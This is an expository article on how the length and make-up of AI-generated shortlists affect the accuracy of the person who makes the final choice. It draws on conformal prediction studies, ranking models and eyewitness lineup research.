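# How shortlists made by AI affect the accuracy of the person who makes the final choice

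## What changes when a person chooses from an AI's shortlist

Many AI systems narrow a large pool of candidates, such as possible answers, labels or faces, to a shortlist, from which a person (the chooser) picks one. Suppose a language model writes twenty answers to a programming question, a scoring program keeps the four it scores highest, and a reviewer reads only those four and accepts one. For the reviewer to accept a correct answer, one has to reach the shortlist and the reviewer has to recognise it.

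Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers something similar. In an announcement that a forum user quotes in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI invites people to generate several responses to one task and "pick the best approach". A practitioner's guide, *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), describes a developer who wants to split a payment module into separate parts for Stripe and PayPal. Codex makes three attempts, which may differ in class structure or in how they keep older code working. The developer compares the three sets of changes, applies the cleanest and runs the tests. This developer sees every attempt, whereas the twenty-to-four arrangement adds a cut that the reviewer doesn't see.

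### Other forms, and what counts as a right choice

The number of candidates on the list is called the set size, written k. For a preference label, k is usually two. An annotator reads two AI replies and records which is better, and developers use these records to train or test models. In labelling with suggestions, a system proposes a few labels for an image or a document and the annotator picks one. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medical experts matching phrases in clinical notes to entries in a very large catalogue of concepts. Face search uses an even larger pool. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an investigator's search that returns, for example, the eight closest faces from a database for a person to review.

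What counts as a right choice depends on the task. Face search has the most objective standard, since two photographs either show the same person or do not, even if nobody can establish which. A suggested label is right if it matches the true category, but in practice the "true" category is often the one a panel of earlier annotators agreed on. Code falls in between, because tests can determine whether a program works, but which version is "cleanest" is partly a matter of taste.

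Accuracy is hardest to judge for preference labels. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) distinguish two situations. In one, a single item has all the value, as when a driver wants the best route. In the other, people rank the items differently, as when Alice prefers horror films and Bob prefers comedies, and neither is mistaken. Song and colleagues also assume that choosers are "noisy", meaning that people sometimes misjudge their own preferences. A choice can then be wrong even when taste is the only standard, because a person may pick a reply that they would rank lower on a clearer look. Researchers can't observe that clearer ranking directly, so they measure agreement instead, either with the same person's later choice or with other people's choices. Agreement is a weaker standard than truth, because two annotators who both like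 long answers may both prefer the one with a factual error.

### The accuracy identity

When the chooser must take something from the list, and the case has a right answer, a simple identity gives the result:

**final accuracy = coverage × pick accuracy**

Coverage is the share of cases in which the shortlist contains the right candidate. Pick accuracy is the share of those cases in which the person chooses that candidate. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which the person chooses correctly, because they can't choose the right candidate when it is missing from the list.

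If coverage is 0.90 and pick accuracy is 0.80, then out of 100 programming questions, 90 shortlists contain a correct answer and the reviewer picks it in 80 percent of those, or 72, for a final accuracy of 0.72. In 18 of the 28 failures, the reviewer picked a wrong answer from a shortlist that contained a correct one. The other 10 shortlists had no correct answer, so no amount of care, training or extra time could prevent those failures, and even a perfect reviewer would reach only 0.90.

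Coverage often has another name, such as the "rank 10 hit rate" in NIST's tests of iris recognition, which is the fraction of searches that return the correct candidate in the top ten. Grother's talk gives examples of misses. He added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with earlier and later photographs of himself. Many of the photographs, including some in shadow or in profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. For one difficult photograph, only one algorithm found the portrait, at rank 15, and for another, the portrait was outside the top 50. An examiner given a list of eight candidates would not have seen the portrait in either case.

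Straitouri and colleagues designed a system that requires an expert to choose from the AI's list. The list is a prediction set, which contains the right label at a stated rate and varies in length with the model's uncertainty. They argue that if experts could answer freely, good results would depend on the experts' sense of when to trust the set, which is often poor. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives the same reason for the same restriction. Some experimental evidence supports the restriction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites earlier work in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from within prediction sets.

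Most reviewers of AI text or code are freer than this. They can write their own answer or ask for another batch. The identity then needs a second term, for the cases that the chooser rescues:

**final accuracy = coverage × pick accuracy + (1 − coverage) × rescue rate**

If the reviewer correctly answers 3 of the 10 questions that have no correct answer on the list, the total rises from 72 to 75. But a reviewer who is free to go off the list can also reject a correct answer that is on it. If that happens on 5 questions the reviewer would otherwise have gotten right, the total drops to 70, and restricting the reviewer to the list would have been better.

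A shortlist can help even someone who could have considered every candidate unaided, by removing wrong candidates that would have tempted them. Straitouri and colleagues model this with a standard rule from the study of consumer choice: when an option is removed, its probability goes to the remaining options in proportion to their own probabilities. Suppose an annotator working alone picks the right label 60 percent of the time, one tempting wrong label 25 percent of the time, and other wrong labels the remaining 15 percent. If the list leaves out the tempting label, pick accuracy becomes 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. With coverage of 0.90, final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80, which is again 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the annotator alone.

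That gain depends on the sharing rule, and psychologists have documented settings where the rule fails. In the worst case, all of the freed 25 percent goes to the other wrong labels. Pick accuracy then stays at 0.60, and final accuracy falls to 0.54, which is lower than the annotator's accuracy without help. Straitouri and colleagues tested this extreme on 10,000 photographs, and their simulated expert still gained, mainly because accurate classifiers often produced a set containing only the right label. Under the sharing rule, an expert who scored 0.947 alone reached 0.987 with the help of a classifier that scored 0.928 alone. Since final accuracy is the product of coverage and pick accuracy, each must have been at least 0.987. These results are estimates based on how people labeled the photographs without help, and no expert used the system.

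The accuracy of the final choice depends a good deal on whether the AI and the person make different mistakes. Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses among three routes and wrongly prefers the second-best one time in ten. If a map service shows her only the best and the worst, her accuracy rises from 90 to 100 percent, even though the service ranks the routes differently than she does. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) prove a more general version in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* They model the AI and the person as imperfect judges who rank the same items independently and with equal accuracy. If the AI shortlists its top two items and the person picks one, the pair finds the best item more often than either would alone. The result reverses when the AI's ordering influences the person's, because the person then repeats the AI's errors.

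### The police lineup

Much of what psychologists know about picking one candidate from a small set comes from research on police lineups. A lineup tests whether a witness recognises the person who committed a crime. The police show the witness one suspect, who may be guilty or innocent, and usually five fillers, whom they know to be innocent (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025, *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*). The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by saying that the culprit is not there.

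Fillers in a lineup help police detect guessing. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* points out that if every member were a suspect, even a witness who chose at random would always pick a suspect. With one suspect and five fillers, a random pick lands on a filler five times out of six, and the police learn that the witness is unreliable. For the test to work, the suspect must not stand out, the police must tell the witness that the culprit may be absent, and the officer running the lineup should not know which member is the suspect.

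In a real case nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty, so experimenters stage the crime. Some participants then see a target-present lineup, which contains the culprit, and others see a target-absent lineup, in which an innocent person takes the culprit's place. With three possible responses to each version, there are six possible outcomes. The counts below are for lineups that showed all six faces at once, in a large online experiment by Ayala and colleagues. Participants saw a mock crime from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Wixted and Mickes (2025) tabulated the counts in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*.

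| Lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Rejected the lineup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-present (1,390) | 895 (64%), correct | 211 (15%), wrong | 284 (20%), wrong |
| Target-absent (1,383) | 94 (7%), wrong | 466 (34%), wrong | 823 (60%), correct |

The 94 is an estimate because the experiment had no designated innocent suspect. Wixted and Mickes counted one-sixth of all picks from target-absent lineups as picks of an innocent suspect.

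When the lineup included the culprit, witnesses in this experiment chose the culprit 64 percent of the time, so pick accuracy was 0.64. Coverage corresponds to the share of lineups that include the culprit, which experimenters usually set near one half. For robbery lineups in Houston, Wixted and Mickes estimated this share at only 35 percent by fitting a statistical model to the witnesses' responses.

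The share of suspects who are guilty affects how far anyone should trust a witness's pick. In *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020) consider a witness with a fairly good memory, who picks a guilty suspect 46 percent of the time and an innocent one 3 percent of the time. If 35 percent of suspects are guilty, a suspect this witness picks has about a 0.9 probability of being guilty. For a weaker witness, with rates of 31 and 7 percent, the probability is about 0.7. To reach 0.95, at least 55 percent of suspects would have to be guilty with the first witness, and 81 percent with the second. Similarly, if a reviewer sometimes accepts wrong answers when no right one is present, an answer they accept from a source with low coverage deserves less trust than one they accept from a source with high coverage.

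### Signal detection

A witness who often picks the culprit may have a good memory or may just be willing to pick somebody. Psychologists analyse recognition with signal detection theory, which measures memory and willingness to choose separately. The theory is easiest to follow when the witness judges one candidate at a time.

In this example, a reviewer reads answers one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Each answer leaves a stronger or weaker impression of being correct, called its strength of evidence. Right answers tend to leave a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The strengths of wrong answers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of right answers a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, here 2, is the reviewer's discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"). The reviewer accepts any answer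 whose strength is above a threshold called the criterion. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm.

With the criterion at 1, the reviewer accepts 84 percent of right answers and 16 percent of wrong ones. Both rates fall as the criterion gets stricter. The table adds a second reviewer whose d′ is only 1.

| Criterion | Reviewer A, d′ = 2: hits / false alarms | Reviewer B, d′ = 1: hits / false alarms |
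|---|---|---|
| 0 (loose) | 0.98 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| 2 (strict) | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.16 / 0.02 |

Someone who recorded only hits could mistake these reviewers for equals, since B with a loose criterion scores 0.84, the same as A with a moderate one. But B pays for it with three times as many false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. A change in willingness to accept moves a reviewer along one curve, whereas better discriminability puts the reviewer on a higher curve. (The "hit rate" that NIST reports for a search is something else: it describes the list, before any person has looked at it.)

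Researchers usually extend the theory to a lineup by assuming that the witness finds the face that best matches memory and picks it if the match passes the criterion. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* describes a six-person target-present lineup as five random draws from the bell curve for innocent faces and one from the curve for the culprit, and a target-absent lineup as six draws from the innocent curve. When Wixted and Mickes fitted this model to the experiment above, they found a d′ of 1.96 and a criterion of 1.41 for a pick at any level of confidence. With those values, the model implies that witnesses reject about 61 percent of target-absent lineups, close to the 60 percent that participants rejected.

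Reviewer A, with the criterion at 1, accepts 16 percent of wrong answers when shown them one at a time. If A sees four wrong answers at once and may reject them all, A will still accept one about half the time, because only the most convincing of the four has to meet the criterion. This assumes that A's impressions of the four answers vary independently, which may well be false when the answers come from one model.

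Researchers draw ROC curves for lineups from how confident the witnesses say they are. Counting only high-confidence picks simulates a strict criterion, and in the same experiment it gives a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.007. Adding medium-confidence picks raises the rates to 0.46 and 0.02, and adding the rest raises them to 0.64 and 0.07.

Researchers have disagreed sharply about whether such curves are legitimate. Classic signal detection theory covers two responses, but a lineup witness has three (pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup). The usual lineup curve plots suspect picks and counts filler picks as rejections. Critics object that this discards evidence about how well the witness can tell people apart. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* defends the practice on the grounds that police care about guilty and innocent suspects,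 and a curve of suspect picks measures how well witnesses separate the two, regardless of how willing they are to choose. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the use of a scale meant for one face on a lineup of six, and propose a model that keeps the suspect's signal separate from the fillers'.

The critics' concern carries more weight for AI shortlists, because police discount a filler pick, whereas any wrong answer a reviewer accepts from an AI's list is a damaging mistake. Counting every pick in the target-absent lineups above as a false alarm raises the rate from 7 percent to 40 percent (560 of 1,383).

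### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A person choosing from a lineup or an AI shortlist compares a few candidates, some of them plausible but wrong, and decides whether the best one is good enough. Coverage, discriminability and criterion mean the same in both settings, as does the distinction between target-present and target-absent lists.

A reviewer can see the question and all the candidates, whereas a witness has to compare faces with a memory. Having everything in view helps less than one might expect. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* describes an experiment in which observers saw a target face directly above an array of ten and had to say whether the person was among them and, if so, which one. The photographs were well lit, full-face and taken on the same day, but observers still made errors on 30 percent of trials,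 both when the target was present and when it was absent. Face-search examiners do much the same task, so the result is directly relevant to them.

Research on police lineups applies less directly to text and code, because people can do more than look at them. The developer in the Codex example runs a test suite, and a reader can check a citation. No lineup procedure can improve the view a witness had of the crime, but a reviewer's ability to tell correct options from incorrect ones depends partly on the time and tools that the designer of the list provides. Reviewers also judge many lists and may learn from the outcomes, whereas Wixted and Mickes repeat the standard advice to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once.

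The other large difference is that an AI list has no fillers, the people known to be innocent who stand beside the one suspect in a police lineup. Any candidate on the list could be right, as in a lineup made up entirely of suspects. Nobody knows in advance which candidates are wrong, so a careless pick can't be recognized as an error the way picking a filler can. Several candidates may be right at once, which makes a lucky guess more likely and leaves "the right candidate" undefined unless the designer counts any acceptable answer as correct. Police choose fillers who fit the witness's description, while an AI system selects candidates that score well, so the wrong answers on its list are the ones it scored highest. If the features that raised their scores also persuade the reviewer, these wrong answers will be harder to reject than fillers of ordinary plausibility.

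Lineup experiments show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. The 64 percent of witnesses who found the culprit were remembering a stranger's face, which some had seen from a simulated distance of 210 feet, so that figure is not an estimate of how often a programmer will find the one correct patch among four.

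## How many candidates to show

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right candidate, but the chooser is usually less likely to pick that candidate when it is listed, because there are more wrong ones to reject. Final accuracy is the product of these two probabilities, so a designer who looks only at the first will tend to make the list too long.

### The trade-off in numbers

The sharing rule from the previous section, which economists call the logit choice rule, gives a simple way to calculate the best length. Each wrong candidate has a weight of 1 and the right candidate a weight of w. The chooser picks each candidate with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, so when a list of k candidates includes the right one,

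**pick accuracy = w / (w + k − 1)**

Given the right candidate and one wrong one, a chooser with w = 9 picks the right one 9 times in 10, and a chooser with w = 99 does so 99 times in 100. The table shows the results of applying the rule to a hypothetical AI system that ranks the right candidate first in 70 percent of cases and in its top ten in 97 percent.

| Set size k | Coverage | Weak chooser (w = 9): pick accuracy | Weak chooser: final accuracy | Strong chooser (w = 99): pick accuracy | Strong chooser: final accuracy |
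|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | **0.74** | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 | **0.89** |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The weak chooser is most accurate with two candidates. With ten, this person is right less than half the time and would do far better by accepting the AI's top-ranked candidate. Among the shortlist lengths shown, the strong chooser is most accurate with five candidates (0.894), but ten is almost as good (0.889), and the true peak may lie between the two.

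Adding a candidate raises final accuracy only if it increases coverage by a proportion larger than 1/(w + k − 1). For the weak chooser with two candidates, this threshold is one tenth, so a third candidate would have to raise coverage from 0.82 to more than 0.90, but it raises coverage only to 0.88. For the strong chooser, the threshold is one hundredth, which the same increase easily exceeds.

If half of a team's reviewers are weak and half are strong, their average accuracy is 0.77 or 0.78 with two candidates, 0.79 with three and 0.77 with five. Three is therefore the best length if everyone gets a shortlist of the same length, although neither group does best with three.

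The calculation depends most on the assumption that cases needing a long list are no harder for the chooser than other cases. That is doubtful, because a longer list adds the right answer only where the AI ranked a wrong one first, and what misleads the AI may mislead the person too. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people working without help made more errors on the examples about which a model was most uncertain. Suppose the strong chooser has a weight of 99 where the AI's first choice is right but only 9 elsewhere. Final accuracy is then 0.80 with two candidates, 0.83 with three or five, and 0.78 with ten, so the list of ten, which looked harmless under the original assumption, lowers accuracy by five percentage points compared with three or five candidates.

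Another assumption can instead make the table exaggerate the damage from long lists. The rule treats every wrong candidate as equally tempting, but an AI's tenth choice is often less plausible than its second. Similarity between candidates also matters, since near-copies of a wrong answer lengthen the list without adding much coverage. Finally, the rule assumes that the chooser examines every candidate with the same care. Someone might do that with ten one-word labels, but probably not with ten code patches.

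### When a short list beats either party alone

The logit rule takes the chooser's skill as given. Donahue and colleagues instead assume that the AI and the person each rank the same n items imperfectly. The AI shows its top k items, and the person picks the one that is highest in their own ranking. The AI's share of the decision therefore ranges from all of it at k = 1 to none of it at k = n.

The proofs use the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking depends on how many pairs of items it puts in the wrong order. A ranking with d such pairs has probability proportional to exp(−φd), where φ measures accuracy. A higher φ makes rankings with many such pairs less likely.

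With three items and φ = 1 for both the AI and the person, each alone ranks the best item first 67 percent of the time. If the AI shows its top two, the list contains the best item in 91 percent of cases. The person picks it from 76 percent of those lists, so the final accuracy is 69 percent. This is a gain of under three percentage points over either one alone, when both are equally accurate and make their errors independently.

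Donahue and colleagues prove that this gain always occurs under the Mallows model when the AI and the person are equally accurate and rank the items independently, and the AI shortlists two. Their proof pairs each case in which the person corrects an AI error with a case in which the person overrides a correct AI choice. Swapping the best item with the item the AI wrongly ranked first, in both rankings, turns a correction into a harmful override. The swap makes the AI's ranking more probable but makes the person's ranking less probable by at least the same factor. Each harmful override is therefore no more probable than the correction it is paired with, and some are less probable.

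For longer lists, they relied on simulations with five items and a different model, in which the person and the AI each see every item's value with some random error. With lists of two, three or four items, the two did better together than either did alone. Song and colleagues later proved that the person gains from any list longer than one item but shorter than the full set, if the person and the AI are equally accurate and agree about the items that have any value.

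The results change when the AI presents its items as a ranking and the person takes that ranking as a starting point, which Donahue and colleagues call anchoring. In the fully anchored version, the person's errors scatter around the AI's order instead of the true one. Swapping the two items then only relabels them from the person's point of view, so the person's ranking is no less probable than before, and the spoiled cases outweigh the rescued ones. Showing more than one but fewer than all n items therefore gives lower accuracy than the AI alone, however accurate the person is. In the three-item example, final accuracy drops from 69 to 55 percent, although coverage stays at 91 percent.

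Full anchoring is an extreme assumption because it means the person has no independent information about which item is best. When Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring, with the AI's order contributing a quarter or a half of the person's judgement, the person and the AI still did better together than either did alone if the list was short enough. A designer who suspects that reviewers rely on the AI's order therefore has a reason to shorten the list.

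The benefit of a shortlist also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, and by how much. With three items and a list of two, a person whose φ is up to 30 percent higher than the AI's (for values of φ up to 1) still chooses better with the AI's help. When the AI is more accurate, the pair does better than the AI alone only if the difference in φ is around 1 percent. For example, if the AI's φ is 1.3 and the person's is 1, the AI alone finds the best item 74 percent of the time and the pair only 71 percent. Once the AI's list nearly always includes the best item, improving the AI further helps little, because the person's errors in the final choice limit the pair's accuracy.

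### Why an AI that makes different mistakes can help more

In these examples, the AI and the person tend to confuse the same items because their rankings are noisy versions of the same true order. Song and colleagues analyse what happens when the AI's underlying order differs from the person's, including the special case where only the best item has value, as in questions with one right answer.

For that task, the most helpful AI ranks the best item first and reverses the order of everything else. Its list tends to pair the right answer with the wrong answers that the person finds easiest to reject. In the three-item example, suppose the AI's underlying order is best, worst, second-best, and its φ is still 1. It ranks the best item first, and includes it on the list, just as often as before, but final accuracy rises from 69 to 74 percent because the second-best item appears on fewer lists.

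The benefit disappears if the AI and the person disagree about the best item. Song and colleagues prove that moving the best item down the AI's order always hurts. When several items have value, disagreement also hurts if the person is very unreliable or the disputed items are all nearly as good as the best. Two AI systems with the same accuracy and coverage may therefore differ in how much they help a particular reviewer, and a designer can find out which is better only by testing them with reviewers. Both papers' results come from mathematical models of choosers, and neither paper tested its predictions on people.

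### Lists whose length follows the model's uncertainty

A fixed-length shortlist has the same number of candidates for easy and hard cases, whereas a prediction set gets longer as the model becomes less certain. The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, and Cresswell and colleagues describe its standard form.

1. The designer collects calibration cases, which resemble the cases the system will meet and have known right labels.
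2. For each case, the designer computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right label. A high score means that the model found the right label implausible.
3. The designer sorts the scores and finds a threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With n cases and an allowed error rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
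4. For each new case, the system shows every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the system shows every label with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives its labels probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the chooser sees one label. When the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the chooser sees three.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score. A poor model needs longer lists to meet the target. The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so coverage can be well below 90 percent for a difficult subgroup, such as the cases with the longest lists.

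### Do people choose better from prediction sets?

Cresswell and colleagues tested this in a preregistered randomised experiment with three tasks. One task was to name everyday objects in photographs taken from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds. Another was to match Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset to one of ten emotions. The third was to decide what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a political party.

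For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers calibrated the prediction sets to contain the right label as often as the top-3 lists did, so that a difference in how often it appeared could not explain any advantage. They told participants how often the lists contained the right answer, but let them choose a label that was not listed. Participants saw the correct answer after each response.

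| Task | Coverage of top-3 lists | Coverage of prediction sets | Average length of prediction sets | Accuracy of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 83.3% |
| Emotions in comments | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 67.2% |
| Types of name | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 91.1% |

People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 of a standard deviation between participants. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with prediction sets and 55.4 percent with top-3 lists. In every task, the prediction sets contained the correct answer slightly less often than the top-3 lists did on the test data, which if anything put them at a disadvantage. People with top-3 lists were more accurate than people with no help on two tasks, but on the photographs the improvement was small enough to be due to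 chance.

The prediction sets may have helped more than the top-3 lists because they were shorter on average or because their length showed how certain the model was. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, since the largest gains came from one-label sets, which were both short and a sign of certainty. A better image model also helped people with prediction sets much more than people with top-3 lists. It produced more one-label sets, while the top-3 lists always had three labels.

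A follow-up on the emotions task tested longer sets, built with a less efficient method. Average length rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 percent. People were about equally accurate on sets of the same length under both methods, but the second method produced fewer one-label sets. The fall fits the trade-off but is weak evidence by itself, because the 2.2-point difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error and the researchers ran this comparison after seeing their main results.

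The final column of the table shows that the model alone was more accurate on emotions and names than the people it assisted. For emotions the gap was eight points (67.2 against 59.1 percent), so always accepting the model's first label would have been more accurate than choosing from either kind of list. By the identity from the previous section, people with top-3 lists had a coverage of 0.94 but a pick accuracy of at most about 0.59, which corresponds to a weight w of roughly 3. At that weight, showing a second candidate improves accuracy only if it raises coverage from 0.67 to about 0.90.

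In both tasks where the model outperformed people, its developers had trained it on examples from the same dataset. It had therefore learned how that dataset's annotators used the labels, while participants had 20 practice examples. The model's advantage matters most for emotions, where the "right" label is a judgement. The model had no such training for the photographs, and people outperformed it even without help. But for some objects in that task that the model recognised poorly, including batteries and buckets, people did worse with prediction sets than without them.

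Prediction sets did not reliably save time either. People who were shown them were clearly faster only on the names task, and on the emotions task the group without a list was fastest.

This evidence applies fairly directly to labelling text with a fixed set of categories, at least for non-experts. It applies less well to answers or code that an AI writes from scratch, because no threshold can put a right answer on the list if the model never produced one. A designer can still vary the list's length with the model's confidence, but the coverage target has to allow for cases where the model produced no right answer.

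### Choosing which candidates to leave out

A prediction set is built to include the right label at a fixed rate, without accounting for how the other labels will affect the person choosing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* gives an example in which this works very badly. A case has three possible labels, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which the model estimates exactly. The expert must choose from the labels listed. When A is right, the expert can't recognise it and picks each listed label equally often. When B or C is right, the expert picks A 40 percent of the time but never confuses B with C.

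| List shown | Coverage | Expert's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A, B | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| B, C | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The best list leaves out A, the most probable label. Without A to distract them, the expert is always right when the answer is B or C, which raises accuracy by more than is lost when the answer is A. A conformal method that adds labels in order of probability cannot produce this list, because it always adds A before B or C.

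The paper proves that finding the best list is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in general, and that even guaranteeing a reasonable approximation is NP-hard. It therefore proposes a shortcut that uses the expert's confusion matrix, which records how often the expert, working alone, mistakes each label for each of the others. The algorithm considers the model's top label, then its top two, then its top three, and so on. Within each group, it builds a list one label at a time, always adding the label that most improves the expert's predicted accuracy, and it keeps the best list it finds.

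In simulations, the resulting lists were longer on average than conformal ones but two to three times less likely to contain both the right label and the label the expert most often mistook for it. So a longer list can be easier to choose from if the designer knows which wrong labels the expert tends to pick and leaves them out.

The new algorithm's practical gain over conformal lists looks modest. The researchers simulated experts from the errors that real people had made on distorted photographs in 16 categories. With the heaviest distortion, the expert alone scored 0.60 and the classifier alone 0.79. The best conformal lists raised the expert's score to 0.86, and the new algorithm raised it to 0.87. With the lightest distortion, the two methods tied at 0.96. The simulated experts followed the logit rule that the algorithm uses to predict their choices, which real experts may not do. Most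 of the benefit came from having a well-chosen list at all, so a team without a reliable confusion matrix probably loses little accuracy by using the simpler conformal method.

### What happens to witnesses when lineups grow

Police have had to decide for decades how many people to show a witness, and practice varies by country. Lineups in the United States usually have five fillers (people known to be innocent), while police in the United Kingdom typically use eight and German guidance recommends at least seven, according to *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023). Adding fillers never makes the culprit more likely to be in the lineup. Lineup experiments therefore measure the harm from extra candidates without the benefit of a longer AI shortlist, which is more likely to include the right answer.

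*A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification* (Juncu and Fitzgerald, 2021) combined 14 experiments with 17,088 participants. Witnesses picked both innocent and guilty suspects less often from larger lineups. The best size therefore depends on how often the suspect is guilty and how much worse it is to implicate an innocent person than to miss a culprit. If it is ten times as bad, larger lineups do better at most rates of guilt.

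Experiments by Menne and colleagues show how people's picks were distributed in lineups of different sizes. More than 3,000 people watched a video in which four football hooligans harass a fan of a rival club, and then saw a separate lineup for each hooligan. One experiment compared three faces with six, and the other compared two with five. The researchers drew the fillers for the small lineups at random from those in the large ones, so that differences between the fillers would not skew the comparison. These are the percentages for lineups that showed all the faces together.

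| Faces | Culprit present: picked culprit / filler / nobody | Culprit absent: picked innocent suspect / filler / nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 / 9 / 36 | 26 / 12 / 62 |
| 3 | 49 / 16 / 35 | 18 / 24 / 58 |
| 5 | 41 / 22 / 38 | 15 / 29 / 56 |
| 6 | 37 / 25 / 38 | 11 / 33 / 56 |

Increasing a police lineup from three faces to six reduced picks of an innocent suspect from 18 to 11 percent, which may be worth the loss of correct picks for the police. But with an AI shortlist every wrong pick counts, and by that standard the larger lineup was worse on all three measures. When the culprit was present, correct picks fell from 49 to 37 percent and wrong picks rose from 16 to 25 percent. When the culprit was absent, the share of people who wrongly picked somebody rose slightly, from 42 to 44 percent.

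### Fewer correct picks, but not necessarily worse discrimination

Witnesses can make fewer correct picks from a larger lineup even if they are just as good at telling the culprit from other people. Each additional innocent person might resemble the witness's memory more closely than the culprit does.

The signal detection model makes the point with numbers. Reviewer A from the previous section has a discriminability (d′) of 2 and a criterion of 1. Shown only the right answer, A accepts it 84 percent of the time. With two wrong answers beside it, A picks the right one 79 percent of the time, and with five wrong answers 73 percent. A's discriminability and criterion are the same throughout. If no answer is right, A accepts something 16 percent of the time from a list of one, 40 percent from a list of three and 65 percent from a list of six. (These figures again assume that A's impressions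 of the answers vary independently.)

Two large studies of eyewitness lineups measured how well people told guilty suspects from innocent ones (discriminability) separately from how willing they were to choose anyone. Both found that adding faces beyond the first few had little effect on discriminability. Wooten, Carlson and colleagues (2020), in *The Number of Fillers May Not Matter*, randomly assigned 10,433 people to see a single face or a lineup of 3, 6, 9 or 12. People discriminated better with a lineup than with a single face, but no better with more than three faces. Larger lineups only made them less likely to choose the suspect, guilty or innocent. Akan (2018), in *The effect of lineup size on eyewitness identification accuracy*, reached a similar result in one experiment with 4,401 people and another in which 105 people each worked through 60 photographs. Discriminability was worse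 with a single face than with six, but the number of fillers in a lineup made no difference.

The disadvantage of a single face seems to come from having nothing to compare it with. Researchers had suspected that lineups help only because fillers absorb wrong picks that would otherwise land on an innocent suspect, which *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* calls filler siphoning. Colloff and Wixted tested this with more than 3,600 people in *Why are lineups better than showups*. Some participants saw the suspect beside five similar faces but could not pick any of the five, so the fillers could not absorb errors. These participants were still better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones than people who saw the suspect alone. If the same holds for text, a reviewer may judge an answer more accurately with an alternative or two beside it, even when the alternatives are wrong.

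Menne and colleagues disagree with the view that lineup size doesn't affect witnesses' ability. They fitted a model that divides responses into detection, in which the witness recognises the culprit, and guessing. In both experiments, detection was better in small lineups and guessing was more common in large ones. They tentatively suggest that extra faces draw the witness's attention away from the culprit's face.

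Their data also fit the simpler account fairly well. With independent impressions and a fixed criterion, doubling a lineup from three faces to six should have cut correct rejections from 58 percent to about 34 percent. They fell only to 56 percent, which suggests that people wanted stronger evidence before picking from the larger lineup. In signal detection terms, the rejection rates imply a d′ of about 1.0 at both sizes and a criterion that rose from about 1.0 to 1.3. Those values predict a fall of 11 to 12 points in correct picks, close to the actual fall of 12. This check is rough because it ignores that the suspects stood out slightly from the fillers, but it shows that poorer recognition is not needed to explain the fall.

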